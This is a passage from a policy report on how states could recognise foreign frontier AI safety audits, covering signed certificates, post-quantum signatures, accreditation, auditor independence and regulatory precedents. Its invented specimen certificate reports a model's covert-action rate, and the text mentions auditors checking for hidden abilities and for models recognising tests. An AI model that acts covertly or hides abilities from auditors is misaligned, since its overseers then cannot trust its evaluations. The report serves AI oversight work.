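2. Check the signature with the firm's public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. An altered certificate will fail.
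3. Look up the certificate in the register to confirm that the key belongs to the firm and that the certificate is still valid.

The recipient must get the public key from the register, because a forger could supply a false certificate together with a matching false key.

Redaction complicates the first check, because a redacted report would have a different hash from the full one. The auditor can solve this by hashing each paragraph separately and listing all the hashes in a signed index. A reader could then verify every remaining paragraph and count the missing ones, but could not judge whether the developer was right to remove them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor also attest that any published summary is fair.

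Some material should not be public, such as unfixed security flaws or the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard. The auditor can put it in a confidential annex and list the annex's title, holder and hash at item 11. If the Swiss regulator later obtained the annex under a confidentiality agreement, it could use the hash to confirm that it had the version the auditor signed. If the developer refused to share the annex, the regulator would at least know that it existed.

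A hash can leak a secret that is easy to guess. Suppose a withheld paragraph is a standard sentence that gives a refusal rate from 0.0% to 100.0%, to one decimal place. A computer could hash all 1,001 possible versions in a moment and find the match. The auditor should therefore add a long random value to each confidential passage before hashing it, and disclose that value only to people allowed to read the passage.

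These techniques prove that the annex is unchanged, but its content could still be wrong. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a way to test confidential claims directly. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, lets an evaluator run private tests on a developer's private model, using a program both have agreed on. Each side learns only the result. The board warns that this protection would probably not withstand every state-level attacker. Brundage and colleagues report a trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For the next few years, a foreign regulator will more likely have to read the annex.

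### Choosing a signature standard

Anyone who broke the signature scheme could sign a clean result in any auditor's name, and the recipient's software would accept it. This danger became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, so designers cannot tell from the statement which older signature schemes remain sound.

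They do not need to know, because a new certificate has no old software to support. According to the statement, the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. These standards are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Both companies are moving their systems to these standards by mid-2027.

Starting with these standards made sense even before the announcement. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) sets out NIST's plan to replace signature schemes that quantum computers could break. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the older families that most current signatures use, at all approved key sizes after 2030. A court might need to verify a certificate from 2028 long after that.

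The post-quantum standards are also open to some doubt. ML-DSA, one of NIST's signature standards, relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some related problems much faster than expected when they are extremely large. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that ML-DSA uses far smaller sizes and remains unbroken, but that experts should reassess its strength. A group of cryptographers reached a similar view in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), estimating that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest version of ML-DSA. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that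 Anthropic is nonetheless "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run. These lattice results are separate from the weaknesses announced on 5 December.

CIRG recommends using the highest security level that an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics and making each scheme easy to replace. An auditor could sign each certificate with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies on hash functions instead of lattices. If recipients required both signatures, a forger would have to break both schemes. At the highest security level, the more compact form of SLH-DSA produces a signature of about 30 kilobytes, compared with less than 5 for ML-DSA. That size is trivial for a document that an auditor issues a few times a year, but a QR code holds only about 3 kilobytes, so the code on a printed certificate should link to the register.

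Signature schemes that have not yet become standards are a riskier choice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers using an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack takes a few hours against a reduced version, and *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code to confirm that it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. No production system was affected, but an audit scheme that had adopted HAWK early would have had to replace it.

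The chosen standards must also be replaceable. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, advises operators of national security systems to list where they use digital signatures and to leave room for future algorithms. An audit certificate should likewise name its signature and hash algorithms so that software can apply the right ones. The register adds protection by storing each certificate's hash and date of issue. If somebody broke both algorithms in 2035 and forged a certificate dated 2028, the register would have no matching entry. This works only if the register's operator moves its records to new algorithms before the old ones fail.

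### A completed specimen

Suppose the auditor in Chicago has finished one of the first Illinois audits, and a public register of certificates exists by then. The developer, its model Heron 4 and all the findings are invented. The hashes are shortened.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Developer | Tamarack Systems, Inc., Delaware, United States |
| 2. Model and version | Heron 4, version 4.1; hash of weights 91d2…7ae4 |
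| 3. Deployment covered | Tamarack's hosted chat service and programming interface, with standard filters and web search. Storage of weights included. Copies on customers' servers and internal research models not included |
| 4. Standard applied | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, rules on frameworks and transparency; Tamarack's safety framework, edition of 1 January 2028 |
| 5. Auditor and accreditation | Lakeshore Assurance LLP, Chicago; lead auditor Miriam Osei. Accreditation for frontier AI audits: none |
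| 6. Access given | Model with and without safeguards; partial access to internals; samples of training data and of training and test logs; release decisions; 23 staff interviews. Refused: two incident reports, on grounds of legal privilege |
| 7. Dates | Work done 10 January to 5 May 2028. Issued 19 May 2028. Expires 19 November 2028, or earlier on new weights, a new tool, a looser filter or a serious incident |
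| 8. Assurance level | AI Assurance Level 2 (moderate), definitions of January 2026 |
| 9. Result, with exceptions | B, qualified. Exceptions: Tamarack released 2 of 14 updates without the security review its framework requires; the auditor could not assess the two withheld incidents. Covert actions: 2% of test runs and 3% in simulated ordinary use (95% interval 1% to 5%); the framework's limit is 10%. Not examined: accuracy of medical advice |
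| 10. Register number | 7K3Q-92XD-M4 |
| 11. Linked documents | Full report, 212 pages, hash 4b7e…c019. Index of paragraph hashes, e630…18bf. Confidential annex on unrepaired weaknesses, hash a85c…02d7, held by the auditor and open to regulators under a confidentiality agreement. All hashes: SHAKE256 |
| 12. Signature | Lakeshore Assurance LLP, signed with ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-SHAKE-256s; public keys in the register |

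The Swiss regulator could see within minutes that the certificate does not cover a hospital running Heron 4 on its own servers, and that nobody checked the medical advice. It could also ask Tamarack about the two withheld incidents before deciding how much to rely on the rest of the certificate.

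## Deciding whose audits count

The Chicago firm Lakeshore Assurance had to write "none" for its accreditation at item 5 of the Heron 4 certificate, because no accreditation body appears to cover frontier AI audits.

An apostille does not fill this gap, because it confirms that a signer held a certain office, which helps a foreign reader only if the office has a settled meaning. British law determines who may register births and what a registrar must do, so a clerk in Mexico City learns something useful from the word "Registrar" at item 3. Anybody can adopt the title "frontier AI auditor". If Illinois made Lakeshore's lead auditor, Miriam Osei, a public official, an apostille could confirm her title, but the Swiss regulator would still have to find out what Illinois required of its holders.

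Companies that buy audits are also unsure which firms to hire to check their compliance with the growing number of AI rules, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability*.

### How accreditation crosses borders

Other industries deal with unfamiliar auditors through accreditation. In April 2026, for example, the British Standards Institution (BSI) certified WPH Digital, an AI and IT consultancy in Singapore, to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI. A customer in Brazil who has never heard of BSI can rely on three layers of checking:

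1. BSI audited WPH Digital's management system against ISO/IEC 42001.
2. National accreditation bodies assessed BSI. BSI (2026) lists three that have accredited it for this work: UKAS in the United Kingdom, ANAB in the United States and RvA in the Netherlands. Assessors from such a body typically read a certifier's files and watch its auditors at work.
3. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluated those three bodies against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies.

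Accreditation bodies that pass this peer evaluation can sign a worldwide arrangement run by Global ACI. Signatories agree to recognise each other's accreditation programmes and competence as equivalent (Global ACI, 2026). UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The Brazilian customer therefore needs to trust only Brazil's own accreditation body, much as a Mexican registry office does not need to know any British registrars.

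BSI holds three accreditations, which suggests that acceptance is not quite automatic. If one were accepted everywhere, BSI would have little reason to pay for the other two, unless some of its customers prefer an accreditation body they know.

Accreditation involves much deeper checks than an apostille does. Other countries accept apostilles without anyone first evaluating the office that issues them. Accreditation bodies examine how a certifier works and re-examine it periodically, so they can withdraw accreditation if its work declines.

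Peer evaluation can still fail. Each evaluator has a reason to be lenient because its peers will later evaluate it. Peers are also better at spotting a body that falls below common practice than a fault in the practice itself. If no accreditation body could tell a good test for deceptive behaviour from a poor one, they might all pass peer evaluation.

### From ILAC and IAF to Global ACI

Laws and contracts written before 2026 usually refer to two older organisations. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran an arrangement for testing, calibration, medical testing and inspection. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran another for certification and for checking claims (validation and verification).

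On 1 January 2026 a single organisation replaced both ILAC and IAF (Global ACI, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, 2026). It is a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, and has used the short name Global ACI since 14 April 2026. Its single arrangement covers everything the two earlier ones did. Existing accreditations continue, and the ILAC and IAF marks remain valid during the transition, so a regulator should not reject a 2026 certificate for having an old mark. Six regional groups, including those for Africa and Europe, still support the peer evaluations.

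Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025, all from certifiers that the arrangement's signatories had accredited. Almost half were for ISO 9001, the quality management standard. The survey included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time, though BSI says few organisations are certified to it.

Lakeshore could not join Global ACI, because membership is open only to accreditation bodies, regional groups and stakeholder organisations. It would have to apply to an accreditation body such as ANAB. Global ACI's arrangement binds the bodies that sign it, not their governments. The Swiss regulator would have to accept a foreign certificate only if Swiss law or an agreement between governments required it, so Global ACI asks lawmakers to refer to the arrangement in their laws.

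### What the AI standards leave untested

Several standards would be relevant to an AI auditor that wanted accreditation:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company that develops, provides or uses AI | How the company manages AI |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | A body that certifies management systems of any kind | The body's competence, consistency and impartiality |
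| ISO/IEC 42006 | A body that certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 | Additional requirements for AI |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | A body that certifies people | How it assesses people against defined skills |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | A national accreditation body | How it assesses and accredits other bodies |

ISO/IEC 42006, the newest AI-specific standard, was published in July 2025 to ensure that certifiers have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that work with AI (ISO, 2025). According to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), it covers how to choose an audit team, calculate audit time, carry out later checks, and suspend or withdraw a certificate, and it includes a certificate template. Similar rules would be valuable for frontier audits. An auditor like Helen Park, who signed after two weeks and one interview, would have found that much harder if her firm had needed to justify its audit time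 to an accreditation body.

ISO/IEC 42006 prepares certifiers to examine a management system, and it covers only audits against ISO/IEC 42001 (IEC, 2025). A certifier could therefore meet the standard without showing that it can bring out a model's hidden abilities, notice when a model recognises a test or find an undisclosed training run. If the Swiss regulator sees "accredited AI auditor" on a firm's website, it should ask what the accreditation covers.

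A frontier audit can span several existing types of accreditation. Osei's team acted like a testing laboratory when it measured how often Heron 4 acted covertly, like a verification body when it checked Tamarack's claims, and like a management-system certifier when it reviewed the company's release decisions. Accreditation bodies already accredit all three kinds of organisation and could combine the relevant requirements for frontier auditors, but someone would first have to write down what counts as a competent test of a frontier model.

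### What signing the arrangement shows

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) grades 24 countries, not including Switzerland, on 22 aspects of AI governance. One of them combines recognition of certification with dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Researchers at the conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, looked for six facts about each country and used them to assign one of five tiers:

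| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | All six: its accreditation body has signed an ILAC or IAF arrangement, it has an AI cooperation agreement with another country's regulators, and it has the four items below |
| A | Joint investigations with other countries, rulings on foreign AI providers, and either a way to handle cross-border complaints or a review of foreign AI services |
| B | Joint investigations or rulings |
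| C | A way to handle complaints or a review of foreign services |
| D | None of these four |

Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) reached tier S or A, but the grades show very little about how many countries recognise foreign certificates. Signing an accreditation arrangement counts only towards tier S, so a country could reach tier A without signing, and one that had signed but done nothing else would be in tier D alongside countries that had not signed. The grades mainly reflect enforcement against foreign providers. They also depend on what governments publish, because the researchers recorded "No" whenever they found no evidence.

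A signature shows that foreign peers examined the country's accreditation body and found it competent in certain kinds of work, but these may not include AI, and the country may have no certifier accredited for AI. Under a separate heading, independent verification, the researchers asked whether the accreditation body's scope includes AI management systems. More than 40% of the countries reached the top two tiers under that heading, but a country could do so with an official testing programme and published results, even if it had no accreditation for AI.

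The regulator would learn more by looking up the accreditation body on Global ACI's current list, and then the audit firm on that body's own list. Lists from early 2026 may be out of date. For example, Germany's accreditation body became a full member and signatory only in September 2026, according to Global ACI (2026).

### Private auditors, government institutes or both

A state that wants reliable frontier audits could license and supervise private firms, give the work to a government institute, or divide it between the two.

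Private firms have more people. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies, with an estimated 12,500 employees, in the British market for AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. But independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of this market, and the government considers the quality of their work unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum report, which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Very few companies in this market are likely to have the skills to audit a frontier developer.

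Those skills are scarce partly because each auditor needs so many. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the UK government found that all auditors need to understand risks, regulation and the sector they work in. People who audit governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who assess systems need deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. Government institutes need the same people and may not be able to match developers' salaries.

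A government institute might have an advantage in access. Private firms told the UK government that they struggle to get the information they need because their clients worry about commercial secrets or don't know what an auditor requires. Some clients share more than they should, which creates security risks. An institute can use classified knowledge of how hostile states and criminals operate, and a law could give it the right to inspect. Without such a law, as in Britain, an institute depends on the developer's goodwill as much as a private firm does. A developer may also be less open with a public body if it fears its answers will reach the police or a competition authority.

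Government institutes do not depend on developers' fees, but a foreign regulator may still doubt their neutrality because governments want their own AI industries to succeed. The UK government's plan for assurance, for example, aims to make the country the "most attractive home" for businesses that adopt AI. A Swiss official could reasonably wonder whether an American institute would publish a damaging report about an American developer during a trade dispute. A private auditor from a third country might be more credible in that case.

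A mix of government and private auditors is probably the best choice for now. Governments could not easily staff annual audits of every large developer, and their institutes have narrower aims. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, concentrates on security risks from advanced AI. Private firms, however, will rarely have the secret information needed to judge whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon. In Tamarack's case, a government institute could test Heron 4 for the most dangerous abilities, while Lakeshore audited the company's controls and records. A public oversight body would license Lakeshore, repeat part of its work on a random sample of audits, and publish any penalties.

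This arrangement can make it unclear who is responsible for what. Lakeshore and the institute might each assume that the other had checked the cyberattack filters. Both should therefore list what they did not examine.

### Who pays the auditor

Under both the White House accord and the Illinois Act, the developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Every audit firm knows that reporting serious faults may lose it the next contract, even if the developer makes no threat.

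The international ethics code for accountants treats it as a threat to independence if a firm earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed company, or other client of public importance, for two years running. The firm must then tell the client's board and have somebody outside the firm review its work. The same limit would be difficult to apply to frontier AI. If a specialist firm audited all six developers in the White House accord for equal fees and had no other income, each would provide 1/6, or about 17%, of its fees, so the firm would exceed the limit with every client despite having the entire market.

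A strict limit on fees would therefore push the work towards large accounting and consulting firms with thousands of other clients. Such a firm would not depend on one developer's audit fees, but it may also sell that developer tax advice, software or consulting worth far more than the audit. The ban on selling other services to an audit client would then matter more than the limit on fees.

Changing who chooses the auditor would deal with the incentive more directly. Developers could pay a levy to the oversight body, which would use it to assign and pay an auditor for each of them. Tamarack could not then punish Lakeshore for a bad report, though it could still object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, such as one that also worked for a rival. The weakness is that every audit would depend on one body, and a government that wanted lenient audits could appoint people to it who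 would assign lenient firms.

The receiving state could also pay for its own auditor. This would give the Swiss regulator the greatest control, but if 20 states did the same, the developer would face 20 audits a year, which mutual recognition is meant to avoid.

### The dispute over qualifications

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House accord for asking for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. In Desai's example, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Readers would have reason to doubt the report if the evaluator had also helped to design the controls, and customers might take it as an endorsement of the whole system even if the scope left out major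 risks.

Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, and independent review of each auditor's quality. Accreditation would be a further check "where appropriate". Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and discloses this in the article. Stricter entry requirements would probably bring Schellman more work and keep out some of its competitors.

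This interest does not undermine the main criticism, which anyone can check by looking for a definition in the two-page accord. The proposed remedies deserve more caution. Disclosing conflicts and methods would cost a small research group little. Accreditation would cost it much more and, under present standards, would mostly show that it can audit a management system. A non-profit such as METR, which has examined frontier developers' safety claims, could lose out to a firm with better paperwork and less experience of advanced models. Desai partly agrees, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

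The UK government had no audits to sell, though it did want the British market to grow. It compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance in general, not only of frontier audits:

- *Professionalisation* would certify or register individuals who have the necessary skills.
- *Process certification* would give a quality mark to a particular method, such as a bias audit.
- *Accreditation* would assess whole firms.

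The government chose to start with professionalisation because it considered the market too young for certification or accreditation. Methods for assessing AI are still changing, so a quality mark could suggest a consensus that does not exist, and a firm might hesitate to improve a method after paying to certify it. Certification can also be slow. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the cybersecurity of products, took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey. A method for testing frontier models could be obsolete by then. On accreditation, the government found that assurance firms offer too many different services for one set of requirements, and that few suitable standards exist.

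When the roadmap appeared in September 2025, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It accredited BSI four months later. But that accreditation covers management systems, for which a standard already existed, so the government's argument still applies to frontier audits.

Professionalisation will take time too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes it as an occupation taking on professional qualities, usually training or certification and sometimes codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices. The UK government judged it too early for an official regulator for AI assurance and asked a consortium to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a list of necessary skills and a map of the information that different kinds of assurance require. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*,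 BCS, the British professional body for computing, leads the work on professionalisation. The government suggested that certification of people could start with auditing, because it is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

Certifying individual auditors suits a certificate that names its lead auditor, and it could also work abroad. Global ACI's arrangement covers bodies that certify people, and Global ACI (2026) has published rules for moving to a revised version of ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for those bodies. If an accredited British body certified Osei as an AI auditor, a Swiss regulator could check her qualification through the same chain that leads from WPH Digital to UKAS. The main drawback is that a qualified person can work for a compromised firm. Osei's certificate would show that she knew how to test Heron 4, but her employer could still decide how long she had for testing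 and which findings to keep. States will eventually need to assess both auditors and firms.

One possible shortcut is to rely on accountants' existing assurance standards. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, who heads technology policy at the English accountancy body, says that auditors can already apply ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work, to AI, but that it is debatable whether this is sufficient. ICAEW's members would benefit if it were. A general standard can cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and word a conclusion, but not how many attempts to break a safeguard are enough.

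### Signs of a weak auditor

Until a recognised qualification exists, the Swiss regulator has to assess each audit firm itself. It could ask the firm for a few facts before reading the report:

| What to ask about | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Most of the firm's income comes from the audited developer | Few frontier developers exist, and the firm is new |
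| Other services | The firm helped to design the controls it audited | None that would make the audit independent |
| Methods | The firm refuses to publish its criteria or describe its tests | Some details could help attackers, though an outline could not |
| Record | The firm has never reported a serious fault | It has completed only a few audits |
| Accreditation | The firm advertises an accreditation that covers only management systems | The firm states the limit clearly |
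| Team | All the auditors are accountants, or all are engineers | Named outside specialists did the rest |
| Scope | The developer excluded a major risk | Another auditor covered it, and its report is available |

The regulator should give these signs different weights. A firm that audits controls it designed is judging its own work, and no other answer can make up for that. Heavy dependence on one developer is common among specialists, so the regulator should read the firm's audits more closely rather than reject them. Refusal to publish any methods is serious because others then can't repeat the tests or tell whether they were too easy.

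A spotless record is the hardest sign to interpret. Suppose that one audit in five ought to find a serious fault, and that the results of different audits are independent. The probability that an honest and competent firm finds none in *n* audits is 0.8ⁿ:

| Audits completed | Chance that a good firm has found no serious fault |
|---|---|
| 3 | 51% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

A clean record shows almost nothing about an audit firm after three audits, but after 20 it would be strong evidence of a problem, unless the firm worked only for unusually careful developers. There are so few frontier developers, each audited roughly once a year, that a single firm may need several years to complete 20 audits. An oversight body could check the firm sooner by repeating parts of its audits to look for missed faults.

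In its certificate for Heron 4, Lakeshore gave a qualified result and listed the exceptions, which is mildly encouraging on this point. The regulator should not rely heavily on this, since a weak auditor might report a few small faults to make its silence about a large one more believable.

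## Recognising the substance of a foreign audit

The Swiss regulator gains little from accepting foreign audits if it has to investigate every foreign audit firm itself. Governments have faced the same problem with medicines, computers, medical devices and aircraft. They agreed on how to check the foreign bodies whose findings they wanted to rely on, and when to refuse those findings.

| | Medicine factories (EU and US) | IT security products (Common Criteria) | Medical devices (EU and Switzerland) | Boeing 737 MAX (US and Europe) |
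|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states recognise | Factual findings from factory inspections | Certificates, up to a fixed assurance level | Certificates of compliance with matching rules | US findings that a design meets safety rules |
| Who checked whom | Each side assessed the other's inspectorates | Members' experts assess each body that issues certificates | Each side vetted its own certifiers, and the other could challenge them | Europe's regulator reviewed selected parts of the US work |
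| How long it took | 21 years from the first agreement to full operation for human medicines | Two years to revise the arrangement | Almost 19 years in force, then a lapse in one day | 19 days from US to European approval |
| What a state may refuse | A document with specific signs of a problem | Certificates above the cap, or any that its law forbids it to accept | Certificates from a body whose competence it has successfully challenged | Any design it considers unsafe |
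| How recognition ends | One side suspends an inspectorate and gives reasons | The certificate expires, or its issuer loses its status | The rules change and nobody updates the agreement | A grounding order takes effect at once |

### Medicine factories in the EU and the United States

An Irish factory that sells medicines in the United States must satisfy both countries' rules on equipment, hygiene and records, and for years it could expect inspectors from both. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections. They never fully implemented the agreement, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

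In the second attempt, the EU and the US began by studying each other's methods from 2014. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) watched British and Norwegian auditors examine Sweden's inspectorate under the EU's Joint Audit Programme, in which two countries audit the inspectorate of a third. By March 2017, the FDA had observed 13 more of these audits (RAPS, 2017).

A new annex to the 1998 agreement, in the EU–US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), then required each side to assess the other. The EU audited the FDA and compared the two sets of manufacturing rules. The FDA assessed 28 countries' inspectorates for human medicines, and each had to send it:

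- the report of an audit that the FDA had been invited to observe
- a conflict-of-interest questionnaire signed by a senior official
- four inspection reports, with the training files of the inspectors who wrote them
- its procedures for training inspectors and finalising reports
- a list of the factories it supervised

The FDA judged whether an inspectorate had enough resources, qualified inspectors and the power to act against dangerous products. It did not require the inspectorate to work exactly as the FDA does.

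The FDA promised a decision within 70 days of receiving the translated papers and assigned two teams. At that pace, 28 assessments would take 28 ÷ 2 × 70 = 980 days, or about two years and eight months. The first papers were due on 1 January 2017, and the FDA approved the last inspectorate, Slovakia's, 921 days later, on 11 July 2019. The annex would have terminated four days after that, on 15 July, if assessments had still been unfinished.

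Recognition began on 1 November 2017 with the first eight inspectorates. EMA's list now names seven, because it no longer includes Britain's. Animal medicines followed in 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary authorities on 29 May 2026. The arrangement still excludes human vaccines.

Under the annex, accepting a document means relying on its factual findings. If Irish inspectors report that a factory skipped 3 of 40 sterility tests, the FDA accepts that this happened and decides for itself what follows under American law.

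The FDA can refuse a report in specific circumstances, such as when the report contradicts itself or patients have received defective medicines from the factory. It must give its reasons, and can ask the inspectors for an explanation. It can also ask the Irish authority to inspect the factory again, naming the points to examine. If the authority declines, the FDA can inspect the factory itself. It may inspect any Irish factory at any time, although the annex says this should be exceptional.

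Either side can suspend an inspectorate it no longer trusts. Reports from before the suspension generally remain acceptable, unless health or safety is at stake. Each European inspectorate needs a new audit every five to six years to stay on the list, and the FDA may observe these audits.

Switzerland has its own agreement of this kind with the United States, according to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. The Swiss AI regulator could ask for the same terms, but it would have trouble finding a comparable body to assess. The FDA assessed public inspectorates, whereas private firms will carry out the Illinois audits, and no Illinois body has an explicit right even to read their full reports. Switzerland would need to assess either a public supervisor that examines the firms' work or an accreditation body of the kind that belonged to the old ILAC and IAF networks.

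Another difficulty is that the duty to accept inspections covers only factories in the inspectorate's own territory. Acceptance is optional for factories elsewhere, and EU authorities began to rely on FDA inspections in other countries only in October 2025, after a pilot. A frontier developer may train a model in Texas, test it in London and store copies in several other countries. An AI agreement with the same territorial limit would leave out much of what an auditor needs to see.

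### Security-tested IT products

Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory tests a product such as a firewall or a smart card, and a national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. Some members of its recognition arrangement issue certificates, and others only accept them. Cyprus joined the second group in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

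A country that wants to issue certificates first goes through a shadow certification, in which experts from other members follow a real evaluation. Members' experts then reassess the certification body about every five years. One team's assessment serves all members, so they do not each have to repeat the FDA's work.

The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Like the AI Assurance Levels, they measure how thoroughly evaluators examined the product rather than how secure it is. From 2000, members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. The arrangement they ratified on 8 September 2014 lowered the general limit to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by Germany's information security office. Certificates already issued under the old arrangement kept their recognition.

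A certificate can exceed the EAL2 limit if the evaluation follows a *collaborative protection profile*, a common specification of the security requirements for one type of product, such as disk encryption, and how to test them. The members had agreed on the idea in September 2012 because, according to Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement*, they expected evaluations based on these profiles to be repeatable and comparable. Two countries objected to the EAL2 limit.

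Deeper examinations depend more on the evaluator's judgement, so two good laboratories may reach different results. This is a reason to recognise only the shallower ones. A country can still choose to accept an EAL5 certificate, and a group of European states long recognised higher levels among themselves.

A member may also refuse a certificate if accepting it would break national or international law. Since 2019, certificates have normally expired after five years, and a certification body can lose its standing or withdraw. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and now only accepts them.

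The protection profiles are a better model for an AI agreement than the cap. An agreement that recognised audits only up to AAL-1 would cover only the audits from which a foreign regulator learns least. States could instead agree on exact tests for one ability, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and recognise results from those tests at any assurance level. The rest of an AAL-2 audit would still be useful to read, but nobody would have to accept it.

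### How Swiss medical devices lost recognition

Switzerland and the EU have recognised each other's product certificates since 2002. Their agreement covers 20 product sectors, which make up 76% of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). A Swiss company that made hip implants could have them assessed once, in Switzerland or the EU, and sell them in both. Each side designated its own assessment bodies, and the other could challenge a body's competence in exceptional cases. Either side could end the agreement with six months' notice.

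For medical devices, recognition ended without any such notice. It depended on the EU and Switzerland having equivalent rules, and on 26 May 2021 a new EU regulation replaced the old EU rules. Switzerland had prepared matching rules, but the agreement still referred to the old ones, and the EU would not update it. The European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021) explains that the EU first wanted a wider treaty on Swiss access to its market. The two sides had been negotiating that treaty since 2014, and the Swiss government broke off the talks on the day recognition lapsed.

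The consequences were immediate:

- The EU stopped recognising existing certificates from Swiss assessment bodies.
- Swiss makers of new medium- and high-risk devices needed a certificate from a body in the EU.
- Swiss manufacturers had to appoint a representative in the EU.

Switzerland, by contrast, continued to accept certificates from EU bodies. *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021* (2021), from Swissmedic, the country's regulator for medicines and medical devices, describes extra provisions that took effect the same day. A year later, recognition also lapsed for laboratory diagnostic tests on samples such as blood, according to Swiss Medtech's *Notice from the European Commission*.

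The Commission did not allege in its notice that any Swiss body had done poor work. An implant that was safe enough for the EU on 25 May was the same implant on 26 May. The Swiss government says that exclusion from the EU's joint market surveillance makes it harder to get information about unsafe devices quickly, so patients may even have lost some protection.

Repairing the agreement has taken more than five years so far. On 2 March 2026 the two sides signed an updated version, which will take effect only together with a broader package (MedTech Europe, *EU–Switzerland relations*, 2026). The upper house of the Swiss parliament sent the package to the lower house in the autumn (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate approves Erasmus+ funding and sends EU treaty to House*, 2026). In November two committees of the lower house disagreed over how to put the deals to a vote (Le News, *Swiss parliament split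 over how to put EU deals to a vote*, 2026).

The new version would oblige Switzerland to keep its rules aligned with the EU's. Swiss law could be worded differently but would have to achieve the result that the EU law aims at. An arbitration procedure would settle disputes. Switzerland would gain more stable recognition in return for following rules that it can help to shape but cannot vote on.

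AI rules are likely to change more often than rules on implants. If each state in an agreement revises its AI rules at random times, once every two years on average, the first revision among *n* states comes after 2/*n* years on average. That is one year for two states and about ten weeks for ten. An agreement that lapsed whenever any member changed its rules would hardly be worth signing.

An AI agreement should include a transition period for existing certificates from the start, because states already in a dispute may be unable to negotiate one. In March 2021 the Commission offered to let existing certificates remain valid until May 2024 at the latest, but the two sides did not agree on this in time.

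### The Boeing 737 MAX

When an American company designs an airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. Regulators elsewhere then approve it for their own airlines, but rely on the FAA for most of the work. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, concentrates on matters such as new technology and points where European rules differ.

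The FAA certified the 737 MAX 8 on 8 March 2017, and EASA approved it on 27 March. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. On two flights, a wrong sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both flights crashed, Lion Air's in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines' on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people.

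China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash in March 2019, and EASA followed on 12 March. The FAA still considered the aircraft safe to fly and did not ground it until 13 March. If the EU-US aviation safety agreement had required EASA to get the FAA's consent, the aircraft could have kept flying in Europe for at least another day.

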